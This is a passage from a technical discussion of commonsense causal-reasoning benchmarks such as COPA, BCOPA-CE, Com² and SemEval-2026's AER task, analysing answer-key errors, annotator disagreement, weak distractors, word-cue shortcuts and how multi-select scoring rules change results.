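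The researchers scored each statement on how close people came to unanimity and how well they predicted the majority. They then repeatedly split the workers into two random halves and compared the scores from each half. The correlation averaged 0.60, where 1 would mean that both halves ranked the statements identically. Part of the shortfall is probably due to chance, since each statement had only about 23 raters, or about a dozen in each half. The statements also included many aphorisms and opinions, on which people agreed less than they did on facts and the physical world. Answer keys are therefore likely to be more reliable for questions about physical events than for questions about feelings, which fits the low agreement on the Social IQa ratings.

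Nguyen and colleagues propose dropping the fixed answer key and placing each model within the range of human scores. The best of their 35 models did better than 64.5% of the people at agreeing with and predicting the majority view, and 25 of the models fell below the human median. One advantage is that human performance becomes a range instead of a single number to beat.

Disagreement among labellers changes scores. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) examined how much a score depends on who supplied the labels. They collected several people's labels for the same items, in a laboratory and online. The online items were sentences such as "He drinks milk", which workers marked as plausible or implausible. Differences in labelling changed estimates of human performance by almost 10 percent in some cases, and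 estimates of ChatGPT's performance by more than 4 percent. A model's lead of two or three points over another may therefore depend on who labelled the data.

### The human check in Com²

Xiong and colleagues asked three annotators with a good background in causal inference and commonsense reasoning to check a random sample of Com², with 100 items from the main part and 100 from the hard part. The annotators averaged 92% on the main items and 90% on the hard ones, and their reported agreement was 94% and 91%, respectively.

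The annotators had the causal graphs as well as the questions, so these figures aren't human scores on the test itself. In most main questions the right answer is the last event of a chain in the graph, so someone with the graph can look for the matching option without working out what would probably happen, or even finding the answer plausible. The check can detect an item whose answer doesn't follow from its own graph, but not a graph that is wrong or a question that has two good answers for someone who can't see the graph.

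The check is a useful test of consistency, and 92% is a decent result. The other 8% could be annotator mistakes or items in which gpt-4o-mini strayed from its graph. If all of them were faulty items, the main part would contain about 200. The 90% on the hard part is more difficult to interpret, because Xiong and colleagues describe building those items from summaries of detective stories, without causal graphs like those of the main part. It is unclear what the annotators used as a graph for a Sherlock Holmes story.

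For a human baseline, people would have to answer under the same conditions as the models, with only the question and the options. This would help explain why gpt-4o-mini scored only 59.5% on the main part of the test without the graphs, although it had written the questions and answers itself. The questions may be hard for the model, or they may not contain enough information for anyone to recover the answer determined by the graph. A human score of 90% would favor the first explanation, while a score of 60% would favor the second.

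### Errors in the printed items

Xiong and colleagues print one example of each question type, five from the main part and three from the hard part, and readers can check these for themselves.

The transition item about building a bookshelf asks for the first step. Gathering materials and tools is a sensible answer, although a beginner might well start with one of the wrong options, attending a woodworking workshop. But a transition question is supposed to ask for the last event of a sound chain, so this item doesn't test what its type is meant to test. Someone who checked only whether the answer was right would still approve it.

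Another question is what would eventually have happened if Sarah had ignored her symptoms completely. The correct answer in the key is a sudden health crisis, and a wrong option is that she would have felt better after a short period. The reason given in the worked solution is that recovery is too optimistic. But the question gives no hint of what the symptoms were, and most coughs and headaches go away without treatment. Here the uneventful ending is among the options and may well be the most likely, yet a model that chooses it gets no credit.

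The worst error is in the hard part, in an item based on Arthur Conan Doyle's story "Silver Blaze". A racehorse has vanished, and its trainer, John Straker, is dead on the moor. The question is who is most likely responsible for the death and the disappearance. The item is labelled counterfactual, but the question isn't about what would have happened if something had been different. The answer key names Fitzroy Simpson, who had bet heavily against the horse.

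In the story, Simpson is innocent. Straker led the horse out at night, planning to injure its leg slightly so that it would lose the coming race, but the horse panicked and kicked him in the head. Straker is one of the four options and clearly the best of them, but the worked solution rules him out because he is the victim. Yet the item includes the clue that Sherlock Holmes uses to solve the case, which is that the dog in the stables did not bark. This suggests that the dog knew the intruder. A model that follows this clue to Straker, or that remembers the story, is marked wrong for not choosing the obvious suspect.

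Two other detective items have less serious problems. In one about a stolen coronet, the answer depends on a booted man's footprints in the snow, which appear in the worked solution but not among the facts in the printed question. The strongest evidence in the question is against Arthur Holder, whose father saw him with the coronet in his hands. The other item asks how people could have prevented a bride from leaving her wedding breakfast with a former fiancé. Running background checks on all the guests is correct according to the answer key, but limiting the guests to close family is not. It's hard to see why only the first would work.

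These eight examples can't establish an error rate for all 3,754 items, because the researchers picked them as illustrations and they may not be typical. Even in a random sample of eight, one plainly wrong answer would be compatible with a true error rate anywhere from under 1% to just over 50%.

A random audit would give a usable estimate of how many answer keys are wrong. An auditor could draw 50 items from each of the eight tasks, five in the main part and three in the hard part, for a total of 400. Several people would answer each item without seeing the key or the graph, with the option of marking it as having no good answer or more than one. Another reviewer would then check every item where the majority disagreed with the key, using the original story if there is one. If 40 of the 400 keys were wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 7% to 13%, though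 an exact estimate would weight the tasks by size. Sampling by task would also show whether the errors cluster, for instance in the intervention items, whose instructions contradict each other.

### One key, graded keys and disputed items

When each question has a single right answer, a program can mark thousands of answers in seconds at almost no cost, and two laboratories that use the same key can compare their results directly. Human judgement is slower and more expensive. Palta and colleagues spent $1,052 on their 250 questions, and at the same rate Com² would cost about $16,000.

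The comparison is fair, however, only if faulty questions affect all models equally, and in that study they did not. On Social IQa, Yi 9B, a small open model, scored 87.0% and GPT-4 scored 81.7%. On the questions where the ratings supported the answer key, Yi 9B scored 91.0% and GPT-4 scored 89.9%. Most of Yi 9B's lead therefore came from 26 doubtful questions, on which it matched the key 73% of the time and GPT-4 did so 54% of the time.

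One alternative is a graded key, which gives each option credit according to how many people chose it. If six people out of ten choose the missed train, three choose a late arrival at work and one chooses a new charger, the options could earn 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A model that always chose the most popular option would score less than 100%, so the benchmark's makers would also have to report the highest possible score.

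A graded key requires each annotator's answers, and most benchmark makers publish only the final key. *TG-CSR* (Santos, Mulvehill and colleagues, 2023) is an exception and describes the separate labels of all six of its annotators. A popular answer about a cause can also be wrong. Many people believe that going out with wet hair gives you a cold, and a graded key would reward a model for agreeing with them. In "Silver Blaze", a panel that had not read the story might give the answer "Simpson" most of the credit.

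Benchmark makers can also drop items on which people disagree. Cao and colleagues dropped the most disputed pairs, and COPA's makers replaced 26 items. This removes many bad questions, but also good ones that are hard. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* describes a story-similarity task whose organisers later rechecked the items that most systems had got wrong. They found no clear labelling errors, only very ambiguous cases.

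Dropping items that people disagree about is particularly risky in a test of depth or breadth. Each added link makes the end of a causal chain less certain, so people are more likely to disagree about long chains. For the same reason, they are more likely to disagree about questions with many plausible alternatives. The filter therefore removes more of the deep and broad questions than of the simple ones, and the long chains that remain have unusually obvious endings. A model could then do well on the remaining four-step questions without being good at following four steps. Benchmark makers can limit the damage by keeping disputed items in a separate set and publishing how many they moved there at each chain length.

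## Writing the wrong answers

A model needs only enough knowledge to reject the wrong options, so those options largely determine what a question tests. A good distractor, such as the stolen wallet in COPA, is close to the event in topic, wording or timing but has no causal link to it.

Suppose a river floods a town, and the question is what caused the flood. The right answer is that heavy rain fell for three days. A test maker could put it beside any of these four sets of wrong options:

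| Wrong options | What a model needs to reject them |
|---|---|
| A bakery raised its prices; a singer released an album; a museum bought a painting | Topic: rain and floods go together, and the rest do not |
| The river froze the next winter; a ferry service opened a year later; an angler caught a record pike the following May | Time order: a cause can't come after its effect |
| Families slept in the school hall; shopkeepers threw out wet stock; the mayor asked for emergency money | Causal direction: these are results of the flood |
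| The climate had warmed for decades; the town stood on low ground; the council had put off building a flood wall | Directness: these made a flood more likely or worse, but did not set it off |

A score of 95% would mean something different with each set. A program that counts which words appear together could score that high on the first. Effects also come later than the event, so a model that can put events in order can reject the third set as well as the second. But a flood's effects are as closely associated with it as its causes are, so a model that relies on association may choose them. A model can't use topic, order or direction to reject the answers in the fourth set.

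### Giveaway words in COPA

COPA's distractors were meant to be impossible to rule out by word association, but the wording of the options contained a simpler clue. In *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019) trained RoBERTa, a language model of the time, on COPA items without their premises. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its handler's unintended cues.) Without a clue in the two options, the model should have scored 50%, but it averaged 59.6%.

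The clues were ordinary words. In 106 of the 500 training items, the word "a" appeared in only one of the two options, and that option was right 57.5% of the time. The figure was 61.8% for "was" and 38.8% for "the", so when only one option contained "the", that option was more often wrong than right. Each word is a weak clue by itself, but a model can combine them.

Kavumba and colleagues then split the 500 test items into 190 "easy" items, which the model without premises got right in all three training runs, and 310 "hard" items. They also wrote Balanced COPA, a training set that adds a second premise to each original item so that the wrong option becomes the right one. For example, the options for the man with the broken toe are still a hole in his sock and a dropped hammer, but in the new premise he hid his feet, so the hole in his sock is the right answer. Because every option is right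 once and wrong once, its words no longer predict the answer.

The table gives accuracy on the original test items for RoBERTa and BERT, a slightly older model. "Half" means a version of Balanced COPA cut to the size of the original training set.

| Model | Training set | All items | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Original | 76.5 | 83.9 | 71.9 |
| BERT | Balanced | 74.5 | 74.7 | 74.4 |
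| BERT | Balanced, half | 74.3 | 76.8 | 72.8 |
| RoBERTa | Original | 87.7 | 91.6 | 85.3 |
| RoBERTa | Balanced | 89.0 | 88.9 | 89.0 |
| RoBERTa | Balanced, half | 86.1 | 87.4 | 85.4 |

Balancing nearly closed the gap between easy and hard items. Most of the improvement on hard items probably came from doubling the training data, since the improvement shrank to less than a point with the half-sized set. Balancing itself removed an unearned advantage on the easy items, which was small overall, as BERT's total score fell by only two points. A current model that answers COPA without training on its items also has less opportunity to learn these particular word patterns.

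### True effects offered as causes

Balanced COPA doesn't control for similarity in meaning. In *Doing Good or Doing Right?*, Han and Wang (2021) found that a program that only measured how similar each option was to the premise scored 66.8% on COPA, while BERT scored 69.5%. They then added the premise as a third option, which people would never choose because an event can't cause itself. BERT's accuracy fell to 11.6%, compared with 59.3% when the third option was a random sentence. DeBERTa, the strongest model they tried, fell from 90.8% to 77.9%.

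Their new test, BCOPA-CE, uses a much more natural distractor. Each COPA test item already had a premise and either its cause or its effect, and writers supplied whichever was missing. The cause and the effect became the two options, and each premise appeared twice, once with a question about its cause and once with a question about its effect. In one pair, the premise is that an accident was the speaker's fault. "I was absent-minded" is the cause and "I felt guilty" is the effect, so each option is right for one question and wrong for the other.

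A model whose answer doesn't depend on the question picks the same option both times and scores exactly 50%, regardless of what it has learned about accidents and guilt. The table shows the results for four models. The last column is for models that Han and Wang trained with an added penalty for favoring either option when the question was reversed.

| Model | COPA | BCOPA-CE | BCOPA-CE, trained on Balanced COPA | BCOPA-CE, trained with penalty |
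|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.5 | 51.5 | 51.1 | 64.1 |
| RoBERTa | 86.3 | 73.0 | 69.2 | 83.9 |
| ALBERT | 88.0 | 80.5 | 71.4 | 86.7 |
| DeBERTa | 91.6 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 86.3 |

People scored 98% on COPA and 99% to 100% on BCOPA-CE, so the new items were no harder for them. DeBERTa's 72.3% is also less impressive than it looks. If it told cause from effect reliably on a share *x* of the premises and gave the same answer twice on the rest, then:

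*x* + (1 − *x*) ÷ 2 = 0.723, so *x* ≈ 0.45.

On this assumption, it distinguished cause from effect for fewer than half of the premises.

Training on Balanced COPA made three of the models clearly worse at this, while BERT was already so poor at it that it could hardly get worse. Han and Wang suspect that seeing each pair of options twice made the models rely even more on similarity. A fix for one shortcut can therefore strengthen another, so benchmark makers need to test for both. The penalty reversed most of the decline in the three stronger models, which suggests that they could learn the distinction but that their earlier training had done little to encourage it.

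Scores depend heavily on how researchers train a model and present the question. *Knowledge-Augmented Language Models for Cause-Effect Relation Classification* (2021) reports that RoBERTa scored only 56.5% on BCOPA-CE, and 66.1% after extra training on GLUCOSE, a collection of causal explanations of short stories. All these models are tiny by today's standards, so their scores don't show how well current models would do, but the paired design would work just as well today.

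### Three kinds of wrong option in AER

AER, the task about news events, uses three kinds of distractors. Some are events that happened later than the one in the question. Others share names or keywords with it but did not cause it. The third kind consists of background conditions and indirect causes. Cao and colleagues found these by having GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rate possible causes from 0 to 100, then choosing events with relatively low ratings.

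The pool of later events includes both effects of the event being explained and developments that merely followed it, so a model that picks one may have confused cause with effect or lost track of the dates. The pool of low-rated events can include both distant causes of the event and things that had nothing to do with it. If all three rating models underrate a real cause, it could also end up among the wrong options.

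One printed item is about why videos of the assassination of Shinzo Abe, the former Japanese prime minister, circulated on social media. The answer is that a man fired twice at Abe. The wrong options are that the gunman used a handmade gun, that security staff arrested him, and that Abe became deputy chief cabinet secretary in the early 2000s. The last is easy to reject, but the handmade gun is harder because it was part of the same shooting and may well have made the videos more interesting to share. One could also object that the options omit the direct cause, which was people filming the attack and posting the videos.

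### Heavy rain or climate warming

The same difficulty affects Cao and colleagues' example of a flood, which treats heavy rain as the direct cause and climate warming as background. Most people would probably agree with that division, but it is partly a convention.

In formal causal inference, whether a cause is direct depends on which other events are in the graph. One event is a direct cause of another if changing the first would change the second even with every other event in the graph held fixed. Rain is a direct cause of the flood in a graph that contains only warming, rain and flood. If the graph also includes the river bursting its banks, and rain leads to the flood only through that event, rain becomes an indirect cause.

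Cao and colleagues define the task with a formula from logic:

*K* ∪ {*h*} ⊨ *O*.

*O* is the observed event, *K* is background knowledge and *h* is the explanation that a model should find. The formula means that *h* and *K* together are enough to account for *O*. Rain alone isn't enough to flood a town, since the same rain might do no harm on a hillside. The low ground, the missing flood wall and perhaps the warmer climate all have to be in *K*, and the formula doesn't determine which facts belong there. A reporter covering the flood would treat the climate as background, but a climate scientist comparing this decade's floods with those of the 1950s might treat rain as the mechanism and warming as the explanation.

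A model that chooses both rain and warming gets no credit under AER's scoring rule, although its causal reasoning about the flood may be sound. Its mistake is misinterpreting what the test makers mean by "direct". Teams in the competition could learn the intended meaning from the training questions, but a model given only the instructions has to guess. Test makers can reduce the problem by defining "direct" in the prompt with a few examples and by reporting errors on background conditions separately.

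### "None of the above"

Some AER questions include an option stating that none of the others is a correct cause. Cao and colleagues added it to test whether a model can decline to choose a cause when there is no good one. The model has to decide whether any of the causes is good enough, whereas in an ordinary question it can pick the least bad one.

Replacing one option with "None of the above" can make a multiple-choice test considerably harder. In *WiCkeD*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) did this to a randomly chosen option in most questions from six existing tests, and the scores of 18 open models fell by 12 points on average. Qwen2.5-7B lost almost 20 points, but a version trained in step-by-step reasoning lost only about 7.

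Part of such a drop may come from reluctance to choose "None of the above". When this option replaces one of four answers at random, it becomes correct in about a quarter of the altered questions. A model that used to score 80% but never chose it would lose about 20 points of its overall score on those questions, though it would gain a little on the others because it would have one fewer wrong answer to choose from. Earlier research cited by Elhady and colleagues found a similar reluctance in students.

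A more basic problem with "None of the above" is that most commonsense causal questions ask for the best answer, not the only correct one. Elhady and colleagues left such questions unchanged, because removing the best answer makes the second best the right choice. If a question says that a man lost his balance on a ladder and the option that he fell off is missing, he may still have climbed up it, so "None of the above" is not clearly right. The option makes more sense in AER, where people judged each possible cause separately, but it still depends on the cut-off for a direct cause. If heavy rain were missing from the flood question and climate warming remained, "none" would be correct only because the benchmark's makers chose a cut-off that excludes warming.

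### "Deceptive" options in Com²

Xiong and colleagues instructed gpt-4o-mini to make the wrong options "deceptive" for three of the five question types in the main part of Com². For the remaining two, transition and intervention, they required only that the other options be wrong.

The printed question about preventing disaster on a balloon trip is meant to have deceptive options. Its wrong options are ignoring weather warnings, letting passengers control the balloon, and offering rides regardless of adverse weather. The words "ignoring" and "regardless" are enough to reject these without following a causal chain. A reader who saw only the six options could easily separate the three safety measures from the three reckless ones.

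A better distractor would be a sensible measure that comes at the wrong point in the chain, such as inspecting the burner after landing or buying insurance for the balloon. To reject these, a model has to consider when the burner fails and what could still stop the crash. Carrying a first-aid kit would be a poor distractor because, although it doesn't prevent a crash, it might prevent the "severe consequences" the question asks about.

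Two other printed items have similar weaknesses. In the question about a coin floating away in zero gravity, the wrong options are that it falls to the ground, lands on a table or rolls back into someone's hand. All three depend on gravity, so the question mainly tests whether the model takes account of the words "zero gravity". In the question about a snapped twig and a frightened animal, two wrong options are about "the bird" and one is about "the predator", neither of which the question mentions. Only the right option has "the animal" as its subject, so a model could pick it just by matching words.

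Other items may have better distractors, especially the intervention questions in which one wrong option is the usual ending of the interrupted chain.

### Hiding the question

A quick way to find weak distractors is to remove the question and see how often a model still picks the right option. Kavumba and colleagues did this with a model they had trained for the purpose. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, showed that ordinary prompting is enough. They gave four models only the options from three popular tests, along with a few worked examples in the same format. In 11 of 12 cases, the models did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter would.

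The highest score was 58.5%, for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, a test of how everyday situations continue. HellaSwag was the only one of the three tests in which people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have given the right answers away. The researchers advise benchmark makers to produce all options in the same way. Com² largely does this, since gpt-4o-mini wrote both its right and wrong answers.

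A model that scores well without seeing the question may have worked out the question from the options, so a high score doesn't prove that the distractors are bad. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found that GPT-5, shown only the options, correctly answered 55.7% of questions from ARC, a school science test. They also read three other models' written reasoning. When these models guessed the missing question and chose the right option, their guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time.

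*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) therefore counts an item as having a shortcut only if models choose the right option without seeing the question and also guess wrong about what the question was. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, this reduced the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%.

For causal tests, this correction may be too lenient. In the flood example with three effects as wrong options, a model that sees only the options could infer that there was a flood and then choose the rain because it is the only option that is not an effect. It would have guessed the question correctly, but the make-up of the options would have given the answer away. The 2025 study has a similar case, a chemistry question whose options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only thing not found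 in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced it with a gas stove, this shortcut no longer worked. Mixing causes, effects and background conditions among the wrong options would help, and so would asking for both the cause and the effect, as BCOPA-CE does.

Researchers can also hide just the word "cause" or "effect". Han and Wang did this by choosing the question type at random, so that half the items had the wrong question and no right answer. They reasoned that a model that used the question would keep its usual accuracy on one half and score at chance on the other. For DeBERTa, that would give (91.6 + 50) ÷ 2 = 70.8%, but it scored 87.8%. This standard is rather harsh, because people might make the same choice. If asked what happened as a result of a broken toe, and given the options of a hole in a sock and a dropped hammer, many might choose the hammer.

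### Counting which wrong options models choose

Two models with the same score can have very different weaknesses. Suppose each answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the wrong options for every question are one later event, one event with shared keywords and one background condition. The first model wrongly chooses 200 background conditions, 60 keyword matches and 40 later events, while the second chooses 40 background conditions, 60 keyword matches and 200 later events. Most of the first model's errors depend on what the test makers count as a direct cause. The second model's errors are much more serious because it often chooses something that happened after the event it is supposed to explain, yet both models have an accuracy of 70%.

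Benchmark makers can report these choice rates only if they record the type of each distractor. *METER* (2026) makes this easy with a prompt that requires a language model to write four distractors for each question: one that contradicts the passage, one that the passage doesn't support, one that reverses cause and effect, and one that is true but causally irrelevant. The model must also explain why each is wrong but tempting. The hard version of CausalProbe-2024, by Chi and colleagues, similarly includes false cause-effect pairs among its wrong options. If some types appear more often than others, the fair rate is the number of times the tested model chose a type divided by the number of times that type was available.

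People need to check the labels, because a model told to write a reversed cause may have written something else. Raters can judge how plausible each wrong option is on its own, as Palta and colleagues had people do on a five-point scale, and also say whether it is an effect, a background condition or unrelated. A wrong option that almost everyone calls impossible adds little to the test. If a wrong option's rating is close to the right answer's, either the option needs rewriting or the answer key needs to accept both.

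### When a wrong option is too good

The closer a distractor is to the truth, the more likely someone can defend it as correct. In a COPA item that Han and Wang print, a woman banished some children from her property, and the question is why. The right answer is that they trampled through her garden, and the wrong one is that they hit a ball into her yard. Han and Wang label the wrong answer an effect and use the item to show that BERT confuses effects with causes. But hitting a ball into her yard is also a good reason for banishing the children, especially if they had done it before.

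Language models have had trouble with this balance too. Roemmele and Gordon had eleven models write their own COPA-style items and asked people to answer them. The best, LLaMA2-70B, answered 97.6% of the original COPA test correctly, but only 46% of the items it wrote were valid, meaning that people agreed with its intended answer. In one invalid item, written by a smaller model, some people open an envelope and find either $1,000 or nothing. The intended answer is the money, but nothing in the premise makes it more plausible than an empty envelope. Current models can probably do better, but answering questions well is evidently not enough to show that a model can write them.

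MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the widely used knowledge test MMLU, added distractors written by language models, and average accuracy fell from 79% to 63%. A 2026 audit by Balepur and colleagues, which used models as judges, found that the share of questions with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%, and the share with implausible distractors from 7% to 17%. In one question, the right answer is "zero" and a new distractor is "does not change", which means the same thing.

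These increases don't necessarily mean that the new distractors are worse than the old ones. MMLU has three wrong options per question and MMLU-Pro has up to nine. If each distractor had the same independent chance of being faulty as before, tripling their number would raise the two shares to about 27% and 20%:

1 − 0.90³ ≈ 0.27 and 1 − 0.93³ ≈ 0.20.

Both figures are slightly above what the audit found. Each added option can introduce a mistake, so a causal test with three carefully checked distractors may be better than one with nine unchecked ones.

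Offering an event's true effects as wrong answers to a question about its cause partly avoids the conflict between closeness and correctness. These effects are as close to the event as any distractor can be, and they are wrong for a reason that people can state and check. But some things can be both a cause and an effect of the same event. Suppose the question is why a man can't sleep, the intended cause is "he was anxious about work", and the intended effect is "he was exhausted the next day". A few bad nights can also make anyone anxious, and exhaustion can lead to a long afternoon nap and another bad night. Test makers who use effects as distractors should therefore choose ones that can't plausibly contribute to the event.

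## Scoring questions with several right answers

A test maker who discovers that a distractor is also a real cause of the event can replace it or accept it as a second right answer. Accepting it often makes more sense, because many everyday events have several causes. Suppose heavy rain knocks out a town's traffic lights and floods two main streets, causing a traffic jam. A question with only one right answer would have to leave out either the lights or the flooding. Questions about prevention have the same problem, since there is usually more than one way to stop something from going wrong.

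AER, the decision questions in Com² and CausalProbe-M (the Multiple-choice set of CausalProbe-2024) are multi-select. Cao and colleagues say they chose this format for AER because they want a model to recover the complete set of direct causes. Of AER's training and development questions, 56% have one right option, 30% have two and 14% have three. Multi-select questions are also harder to guess. Four options can form 15 different answers, so a random answer matches the key about 7% of the time, compared with 25% when a model picks one of four options and only one is right.

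When only one option is right, a model just has to find the most plausible one. A multi-select question also requires it to decide how many options are plausible enough to choose. A model might consider the traffic lights and the flooding the two most likely causes but name only the lights. Its answer would look the same as that of a model that had ruled out the flooding.

### Five scoring rules

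Test makers have several ways to give credit for such an answer.

| Rule | Credit for an answer |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if the chosen options are the same as the key, otherwise 0 |
| Com² | The share of the right options that the model chose, but 0 if it also chose a wrong one |
| AER | 1 if the chosen options are the same as the key, 0.5 if some right options are missing but none of the chosen ones is wrong, otherwise 0 |
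| Jaccard index | The number of right options chosen, divided by the number of options that are in the answer, the key or both |
| F1 | Twice the number of right options chosen, divided by the number of options in the answer plus the number in the key |

F1 combines precision, the share of the chosen options that are right, with recall, the share of the right options that the model chose.

The Com² question about preventing disaster on a balloon trip shows how much the scoring rules can differ. It has six options, and the correct ones are A, C and E, the three safety measures. Option F is to offer rides even in bad weather.

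| Answer | Exact match | Com² | AER | Jaccard | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| A | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| A, C, E, F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| All six | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The Jaccard index and F1 both score the answer that includes F higher than the answer that merely omits E, even though F advises flying in bad weather. Someone planning a balloon trip would much prefer the incomplete answer. An accident investigator might prefer the answer with the false option, because a missed cause won't be fixed, while a false lead may only waste some time. The right scoring rule depends on which mistake does more harm in the situation the test is meant to represent.

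Scores under different rules are also on different scales. An answer that selects one of three correct options earns 0.33 in Com² and 0.5 in AER. To get the overall Com² score, Xiong and colleagues average partial-credit scores on decision questions with ordinary accuracy on the other question types.

### When a second cause is worth naming

The rules differ in how sure a model should be before it adds an option. Suppose a model is certain that the broken traffic lights helped cause the jam, gives the flooding a probability of *p*, and has ruled out everything else. Under the AER rule, its expected scores are:

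lights only: (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0.5 = 1 − 0.5*p*

lights and flooding: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

The longer answer has the higher expected score only if *p* is above 2/3. The Com² rule gives the same threshold because it also awards 0.5 for choosing only one of two right options.

Under exact match, the expected scores are 1 − *p* and *p*, so the threshold is 1/2. Under F1, an answer with one option too few or one too many scores 2/3 in this example. The expected scores are then 1 − *p*/3 and 2/3 + *p*/3, so the threshold is again 1/2, as it is for the Jaccard index.

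If the model is certain of two causes and is considering a third, the Com² threshold rises to 3/4. Selecting only those two would score at least 0.67, so adding the third risks a higher guaranteed score. The AER threshold stays at 2/3.

These thresholds can hide how many causes a model has considered. Suppose the model still gives the lights a 100% chance and gives the flooding and some roadworks a 60% chance each, independently of one another. The most likely key contains all three causes, with a probability of 36%, so the model should name all three under exact match. Under the AER rule, the expected score is 0.36 for naming all three and 0.58 for naming the lights alone. The model should therefore name only the lights under that rule, even though it rates each of the three causes as more likely than not.

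A model can adapt to the scoring rule only if it is given the rule. In their prompt for decision questions, Xiong and colleagues tell the model to choose all the plausible options but don't mention that one wrong choice cancels all credit. A model that follows this prompt literally will include an option it rates as 60% likely to be correct, which will lower its score on average. Test makers could avoid this by stating the rule in the prompt.

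### Naming one true cause every time

A system that always named exactly one true cause would do quite well on AER without ever finding a second. On the mix of questions in the training and development sets, where 56.42% have one right option, its score would be:

0.5642 × 1 + 0.4358 × 0.5 ≈ 0.78.

This isn't easy, because the system would have to find a true cause every time, but it would never have to judge how many causes an event has. Naming one option at random would score about 0.27. On the leaderboard Cao and colleagues published, the winner scored 0.95 and the tenth system 0.78.

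The test set had a different mix, however. Karafyllis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 12*, describe the winning system and report that only 18.3% of the 612 test questions had several right options. On that mix, always naming one true cause would score:

0.817 × 1 + 0.183 × 0.5 ≈ 0.91.

This matches the second-best score on the published leaderboard. A high AER test score is therefore weak evidence that a system can find all the causes of an event.

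The mix also changes what a middling score means. On the training and development mix, a system could score 0.78 without choosing a wrong option. On the test set, a system could lose at most 0.09 by leaving out causes, so one that scored 0.78 must have lost at least 0.13 on answers that earned nothing. The tenth system must therefore have chosen a wrong option, or given an empty or invalid answer, on between 13% and 22% of the test questions.

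"Tenth" here means tenth among the 19 systems on the published list, which includes only teams that wrote a paper. Zhu, Wu and Xu (2026) report in *KDW at SemEval-2026 Task 12* that they came eighth, but their system is fourth on the list, so at least four teams that ranked above them are evidently missing from it.

### How the leading systems avoided wrong options

Because one wrong option cancels all credit, many teams made their systems cautious. Terao and Tachioka (2026), in *d-itlab at SemEval-2026 Task 12*, had a language model judge each option separately in several increasingly strict stages. They also used a language model to measure how improbable each candidate sentence was, then trained a classifier on all these results to make the final choice, favoring precision. Their system scored 0.91.

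In *uir-cis at SemEval-2026 Task 12*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce "over-selection" in a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. They made its output less random and took a majority vote over nine answers to each question, and the system scored 0.80. They concluded that suppressing noise works better than recovering missed causes when the scoring rule strictly penalizes wrong choices, as one would expect from the threshold of 2/3.

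Teams could score well without elaborate safeguards. Cao and colleagues note that one team trained GPT-4.1-mini on the task's questions with the options shuffled and scored 0.88, the same as some complicated multi-stage systems.

The winning team, Karafyllis and colleagues, owed its lead to a set of consistency rules applied to the finished answers. The team first filtered out documents that were probably irrelevant and had a model analyse each option before answering. At this stage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.904 on the test set, GPT-5.2 0.912 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.907. The consistency rules then raised the three scores to 0.952, 0.949 and 0.943.

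One rule prevents a system from choosing "None of the others" together with a cause. Other rules rely on AER often having several questions about the same event with different options. If a system accepts a cause in one question and rejects the identical sentence in another question about the same event, a rule makes the two answers consistent. On the development set, these comparisons between questions helped more than any other kind of rule, and no correction turned a right answer into a wrong one.

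The rules don't use the answer key, so they are fair to use in the competition. But they depend on how the test is put together, so they would be little help to someone who asks a chatbot one question about one event. The scores of about 0.91 before the corrections are better evidence of how well the models judge causes.

### Several right options, one cause

A question can have several right options but only one cause, because the same sentence may appear under two or more letters. If that sentence is right, the model has to choose every copy. Karafyllis and colleagues found exact repeats in 509 (22.9%) of AER's training and development questions, while 967 questions have more than one right option. If the repeated sentence were right every time, repeats would account for more than half of the multi-answer questions.

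Other options differ in wording but hardly in content. One question is why Facebook changed its corporate name to Meta at its annual conference. The key contains three options: Mark Zuckerberg introduced Meta at the conference, Facebook planned to change its name to reflect its focus on the metaverse, and Zuckerberg announced that the company was betting on the metaverse. The first almost restates the event, and the other two describe much the same strategy. A model that selects only the planned name change has arguably found the cause, but it gets half credit because its answer is incomplete. Test makers who want to count causes should merge options like these before they write the key.

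The option "None of the others" may also reveal the correct answer. The same paper reports 324 questions that include this option and 324 in which it is the answer. If both counts are correct, the option is right whenever it appears, and a system trained on these questions could learn to always choose it.

### Why models name too few causes

Karafyllis and colleagues also compared 14 models on the 400 development questions, 190 of which have several right options. The models chose too few options in 1,389 cases and too many in only 52. The table gives results for three of the models, in percent. The column for all questions can be calculated from the two before it.

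| Model | Exact match, one right option | Exact match, several right options | Exact match, all questions | AER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.0 | 52.6 | 72.8 | 81.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | 88.6 | 60.5 | 75.3 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.2 | 63.7 | 75.0 | 80.4 |

GPT-5.2 scores higher than Gemini 3 Flash under the AER rule but lower under exact match, so the choice of rule can decide which of two models looks better. GPT-5.2 did better on questions with only one right option, and it earned half credit for more of its incomplete answers. Its lead under the AER rule is less than one point.

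All three models scored 8 to 10 points higher on the test set than on the development set, and Karafyllis and colleagues attribute this to the test set's smaller share of questions with several right options. That seems to explain only part of the gain. Reweighting Claude Sonnet 4.5's development results to match the test set's mix of questions raises its score from 0.83 to about 0.86, roughly half of the rise to its actual test score of 0.90. The test questions were probably easier in other ways too.

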